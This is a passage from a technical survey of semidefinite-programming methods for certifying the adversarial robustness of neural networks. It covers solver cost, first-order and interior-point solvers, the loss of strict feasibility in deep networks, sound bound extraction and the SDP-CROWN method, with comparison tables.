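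1.32 × 10¹² + 1.86 × 10¹² + 0.003 × 10¹² ≈ 3.2 × 10¹² operations.

Adding another 1,385 cuts raises this to about 10.1 × 10¹² and triples the memory. Requiring every entry of P to be nonnegative would add about 485,000 constraints. Each step would take more than 100,000 times as long as in the basic SDP, and the linear system alone would take 1.9 terabytes of memory.

Published estimates differ for this reason. Chiu and Zhang quote a worst-case running time of O(n⁶), which applies when m grows like n². In the basic SDP, m is roughly proportional to n, so the time per step grows like n⁴. The formula also helps explain why Lan and colleagues' earlier verifier used only 6,000 of the 49,800 possible products for two layers of 100 neurons. If we count only these constraints, each step would take about 130 times as long with the full set.

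Splitting P by layer, as LayerSDP does, makes n smaller but m larger. With 784 inputs and five hidden layers of 100 neurons, one matrix with 1,285 rows becomes one with 885 rows and four with 201. Neighbouring matrices must agree on the layer they share, which adds 5,150 equations per shared layer, or 20,600 in total. The undivided problem has only about 2,700 constraints. Lan and colleagues' formula for m includes only one agreement equation per shared neuron. The complexity formula is unreliable here because it treats every constraint as dense, whereas an agreement equation involves only two entries.

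LayerSDP, which splits the SDP, took about a fifth as long as the undivided SDP on this network. On a small network trained to have tight linear bounds, it took 145 seconds per image, compared with 50,733 for the undivided SDP. Most of that 350-fold difference probably arises because LayerSDP also deletes inactive neurons, and such training leaves many neurons stable.

### First-order solvers

Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, avoided solving the linear system. They worked only with the multipliers and improved them with subgradient steps, which need only the slope at the current point.

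They first rescale all N inputs and activations to lie between −1 and 1. For given multipliers, the Lagrangian is then a quadratic function c + gᵀx + xᵀHx/2. Let M be the matrix H bordered by g, with 0 in the corner. Each variable, including the constant 1, also gets a multiplier κᵢ ≥ 0 for the redundant constraint that its square is at most 1. Restated for a minimum, their bound is

margin ≥ c − ½ Σ κᵢ + ½(N + 1)·min(0, smallest eigenvalue of M + diag(κ)).

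If the matrix M + diag(κ) has a negative eigenvalue, raising every κᵢ by the absolute value of the smallest eigenvalue makes the matrix positive semidefinite, and the last term accounts for how much this loosens the bound. The bound therefore holds after every step, however far the multipliers are from optimal. At the optimum, it equals the bound from Raghunathan and colleagues' SDP.

The solver never stores the matrix. It finds the eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector, and each multiplication takes about as much work as a forward and a backward pass through the network. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and the calculation runs on GPUs. For an adversarially trained convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.1, verified accuracy was 88%, compared with 1% for a linear relaxation. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, it was 40%, compared with 6%.

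Later comparisons were less favourable to the first-order solver. Lan and colleagues report that, on one of three small MNIST networks, it verified 64% of images and an interior-point solver verified 80%, although both methods aim to solve the same relaxation. On three deeper networks, the first-order solver verified no images, while the interior-point solver verified between 22% and 76%. Slow convergence is a likely cause, though differences in the interval bounds may also have contributed.

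### Why solvers need an interior

An SDP is strictly feasible if some positive definite P satisfies all its constraints, with every inequality strict. Such points form the interior of the feasible set. An interior-point method solves the SDP and its dual together, and stops when their objective values are nearly equal. If both problems are strictly feasible, their optimal values are equal and both problems attain them. Otherwise the optimal values may differ, or optimal multipliers may not exist.

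An inactive neuron shows what goes wrong. If the verifier knows that the output z is always 0, the interval constraint becomes X(z, z) ≤ 0. No positive definite matrix has a zero on its diagonal, so the interior is empty. Suppose the margin contains the term −z, whose true value is 0. With a multiplier μ for the interval constraint, the best provable bound on this term comes from

−z + μX(z, z) ≥ −z + μz² ≥ −1/(4μ).

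No finite μ proves the bound 0, and even a bound of −10⁻⁶ requires μ = 250,000. The primal solution is just as sensitive, because a solver that tolerates a violation of 10⁻⁸ in X(z, z) ≤ 0 can return z = 10⁻⁴.

Deleting the inactive neuron removes the problem. Ueda and colleagues point out that quickly computed bounds cannot identify every inactive neuron, and conclude that the remaining ones can still leave the feasible set with no interior points. But their proof requires the upper bound in the constraint to be 0. An undetected inactive neuron has a positive upper bound, so the SDP may allow z to be positive.

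### How depth shrinks the interior

Ueda and colleagues call the loss of strict feasibility in deep networks "interior-point vanishing". To measure it, they computed the largest value that the smallest eigenvalue of a feasible P can take. A positive value means the SDP is strictly feasible. They trained networks with 20 neurons per layer on images reduced to 5 × 5 pixels, and used a solver with 512-bit arithmetic. Each row of the table covers 50 MNIST problems. The last two columns come from similar runs with some constraints removed.

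| Layers | Solved | Full SDP | No ReLU equations | No bounds on hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 98% | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 98% | 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 8 | 98% | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 18% | −4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 12 | 2% | −8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.9 × 10⁻¹³ | −4.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
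| 16 | 0% | −1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | −1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

Up to eight layers, the value for the full SDP shrinks by a factor of 12 to 23 with every two extra layers. The negative values must be numerical errors, because any feasible P gives a value of at least 0. The results for ten or more layers therefore do not show whether the interior is empty or only very small.

There is some reason to expect the SDP's feasible set to have a small interior. Any average of the matrices of true computations is feasible for the SDP. At any depth, averaging enough of them can give a positive definite P, unless some fixed linear combination of 1, the inputs and the activations is zero on every allowed input. In a deep network, though, such a combination may be so close to zero on every allowed input that a solver with ordinary precision cannot distinguish it from zero.

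Ueda and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the smallest eigenvalue. It is the smallest value, over all neurons, of

(1 + T)·(squared length of the neuron's weights and bias),

where T is a limit on the total squared length of the previous layer's vectors. One neuron with very small weights can therefore push the eigenvalue close to zero. A deeper network has more neurons and so more chances to contain one. But T usually grows from layer to layer, which raises the limit, so the theorem explains only part of the effect of depth.

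They also tested one problem on each of four networks from earlier verification papers and reported vanishing in all four. This evidence is weak. A solver with ordinary precision gave values of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, −1.3 × 10⁻⁵ and −1.8 × 10⁻⁴. The last value, for a nine-layer network, shows that the error can be larger than both positive values.

### Remedies and harmful constraints

Ueda and colleagues tried five changes on full-size MNIST images, again with 20 neurons per layer and 50 problems per depth. They counted a problem as solved if the primal and dual values came within 10⁻⁶ of each other. The table shows the two changes that helped.

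| Layers | Basic SDP | LayerSDP | ReLU equations loosened by 0.01 | Bounds on hidden neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 14% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 66% |

The other three changes solved at most 8% of problems at ten layers and none beyond that. One replaced the ReLU with a looser function that may go slightly below zero, and another rescaled P. The third rescaled the weights so that no neuron's were very small. (As printed, this rescaling changes what the network computes unless the biases are zero, because it does not adjust each bias for the scaling of earlier layers.)

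Existing methods failed on 41% of the problems, and removing the bounds on hidden neurons solved 88% of these. Ueda and colleagues conclude that those bounds do more harm than good, since removing them loosened the relaxation only a little. But they measured looseness only on problems that every method had solved, which excluded nearly all networks with ten or more layers.

However, leaving out the interval bounds made the results much worse in the experiments of Raghunathan and colleagues and of Chiu and Zhang, described earlier. Removing these bounds can therefore turn a problem that the solver cannot finish into one whose answer is too loose to verify anything. A verifier could try both versions and keep the better bound.

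The averaging argument helps identify which cuts can remove the interior. If some true computation satisfies an inequality strictly, so does any average that includes it, so the cut cannot remove the whole interior, though it can still shrink it. LayerSDP, which adds the upper edges of the triangles, solved fewer problems than the basic SDP at eight and ten layers, although the splitting of P may also have contributed. Constraints that force a combination of vectors to be zero are worse, because they make every feasible P singular. The squared network equations of the doubly nonnegative relaxation do this, as does any φ-cut imposed exactly.

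Redundant constraints can still be essential. Lasserre and colleagues studied binary networks, whose neurons output only −1 or 1, and proved that the basic SDP can give a weaker bound than a linear program when the network has at least two hidden layers. Adding redundant products for each neuron made the SDP always at least as tight as the linear program for a linear margin. In tests, its bounds were up to 55% more accurate. The tested networks had only two hidden layers, so the results do not show whether the added products would cause trouble in deeper networks. Ueda and colleagues recommend testing new constraints on networks with at least ten layers, and ideally more than 20.

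The general method for restoring a lost interior is facial reduction, which rewrites the SDP in terms of a smaller matrix. Deleting a neuron known to be inactive is a simple case, but finding the smaller matrix generally requires solving further SDPs, which can themselves be unstable. Ueda and colleagues therefore did not test facial reduction, but they suggest that a version designed for neural networks might work.

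### Reading off a sound bound

Even when a solver reports success, its P may be slightly suboptimal, and the margin it returns is then above the SDP's minimum. Tightening the relaxation removes some accidental protection against this error. In the unsafe version of the running example, the exact minimum is −0.1 and the SDP's minimum is −0.35, so a solver would have to overshoot by more than 0.35 before the network looked safe. If the verifier has closed the relaxation gap with products of constraints, an overshoot of just over 0.1 is enough.

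The solver's dual value is safer, but only if the multipliers satisfy the dual constraints exactly. Ueda and colleagues found that MOSEK, the commercial solver behind LayerSDP and IterSDP, sometimes violated equations by about 10⁻⁶. MOSEK also has a setting that allows slightly negative eigenvalues, and if the dual matrix S has one, the dual value may be too high. Chiu and Zhang's multiplier bound corrects for this by subtracting R² times the size of that eigenvalue, so the bound is valid in exact arithmetic.

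A computer can still make errors when it evaluates this bound. An iterative method that has not converged overestimates the smallest eigenvalue, because it reports vᵀSv for some unit vector v, which is never below the true minimum. With R² = 1,000, an error of 10⁻⁹ in the eigenvalue changes the bound by 10⁻⁶. Rounding can also make the interval bounds on the neurons slightly too narrow, so that they exclude a true computation.

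Interval arithmetic solves these problems by replacing each number with a small range that certainly contains it. Lasserre and colleagues note that it can make an SDP bound rigorous. They contrast this with mixed-integer solvers, which may assign the wrong sign to a binary neuron whose input is as close to zero as −1.95 × 10⁻¹⁴. To reduce this risk, they gave the mixed-integer solver a margin of 10⁻⁷ around zero. A ReLU is less sensitive to such errors because a tiny change in its input changes its output only slightly. Even a rigorous bound applies to the network in exact arithmetic. The deployed network rounds its calculations, so a complete guarantee must also account for that rounding.

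### SDP-CROWN: an SDP bound without an SDP solver

For input sets shaped like a ball, much of the SDP's advantage is available from a formula. *SDP-CROWN* inserts such a formula into bound propagation. Suppose a layer contributes cᵀReLU(y) to the margin, and its n inputs y lie in a ball with centre ŷ and radius ρ. For chosen slopes g, the verifier needs a number h such that

cᵀReLU(y) ≥ gᵀy + h for every y in the ball.

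Ordinary bound propagation chooses h so that this holds on the whole box around the ball, which makes h lower than necessary. The paper derives a better h from the dual of an SDP, but a direct calculation gives the same result:

1. Inside the ball, (λ/2)(‖y − ŷ‖² − ρ²) is at most zero for any λ ≥ 0. Adding it to cᵀReLU(y) − gᵀy therefore cannot raise the value there.
2. With λ > 0, the sum has a minimum over all y, and this minimum is a valid h. The squared length is a sum over neurons, so each neuron has its own small minimisation.
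3. Where yᵢ ≥ 0, the terms for neuron i form a parabola whose slope at zero is cᵢ − gᵢ − λŷᵢ. Where yᵢ ≤ 0, the slope in the direction of −yᵢ is gᵢ + λŷᵢ. Let φᵢ be the smallest of these two slopes and zero. The minimum for the neuron is −φᵢ²/(2λ).

Adding everything up gives

h = −½(λ(ρ² − ‖ŷ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ).

The verifier adjusts both λ and the slopes by gradient steps. Including λ adds one parameter per layer, whereas an SDP has about n²/2 matrix entries.

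For a ball centred at zero, the best λ gives h = −ρ times the length of the vector with entries min(cᵢ − gᵢ, gᵢ, 0). Consider minus the sum of n ReLUs over a ball of radius 1. With all slopes equal to −1/2, ordinary bound propagation gives h = −n/2 and the new formula gives −√n/2. This is an improvement by a factor of √n, which the paper proves is the largest possible. The final bound improves by a smaller factor because it also includes the minimum of gᵀy, which is −√n/2 in both cases. For 100 neurons, the final bound rises from −55 to −10, which is the exact minimum.

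In a deeper network, each layer needs its own ball or ellipsoid. The simplest method multiplies the radius by the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch a vector. The product of these factors can grow quickly, so the researchers retrained all their test networks to keep it small.

The next table shows the share of 200 test images that each method verified. Times are averages per image, except in the last two columns, which give the time for a single calculation covering all images. The "stretch factors" method subtracts the radius times the product of the factors from the margin at the centre. LipSDP uses an SDP to find a smaller limit on how fast the output can change.

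| Network | Neurons | Attack fails | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | β-CROWN | Stretch factors | LipSDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 994 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 1.5% (1.2 s) | 36% (302 s) | 29% (0.02 s) | 30.5% (62 s) |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 5,598 | 84.5% | 81.5% (12 s) | 0% (17 s) | 16% (257 s) | 77.5% (0.1 s) | 78.5% (0.9 h) |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,858 | 84% | 79.5% (88 s) | 0% (66 s) | 0% (307 s) | 77% (1 s) | too slow |
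| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 5,650 | 47% | 42.5% (10 s) | 24.5% (5.8 s) | 35.5% (63 s) | 36.5% (0.2 s) | 38.5% (1 h) |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 65,546 | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 2.5% (47 s) | 5% (289 s) | 47.5% (1.2 s) | too slow |

The last network has 2.47 million parameters, far too many for a general SDP solver. SDP-CROWN verified 63.5% of its images, while α-CROWN, the bound propagation method it extends, verified 2.5%. But the retraining accounts for much of this difference, since multiplying the stretch factors alone verifies 47.5% in about a second. The retraining may also reduce ordinary accuracy. The fully connected network classifies only 79% of MNIST digits correctly, which is low for this dataset. The formula is also less tight than the SDP, as the earlier comparison with BM-Full on that network showed.

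The advantage is limited to ball-shaped input sets (ℓ2 perturbations), because a set with a separate limit for each pixel is already a box.

In November 2026, Chiu and colleagues addressed the dependence on retraining with the affine-image method described earlier, which avoids axis-aligned ellipsoids. After rescaling, such an ellipsoid is 100 times too wide in the narrow direction if a layer stretches one direction 100 times as much as another. The new method also optimises the slopes together with h, whereas the 2025 method takes the slopes from the box and does not adapt them to the smaller set.

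Scaled diagonal dominance replaces the large semidefinite condition on a matrix S. It requires positive numbers dᵢ such that, in every row i, dᵢSᵢᵢ is at least the sum of dⱼ|Sᵢⱼ| over all j ≠ i. Checking this takes one pass through the matrix, without computing an eigenvalue. The condition excludes some positive semidefinite matrices, such as the 3 × 3 matrix of ones. For convolutional layers, the program evaluates the condition without building the full matrix. Chiu and colleagues say that the method extends to other norms, including separate limits for each pixel, but the gains mentioned earlier are for ℓ2 perturbations.
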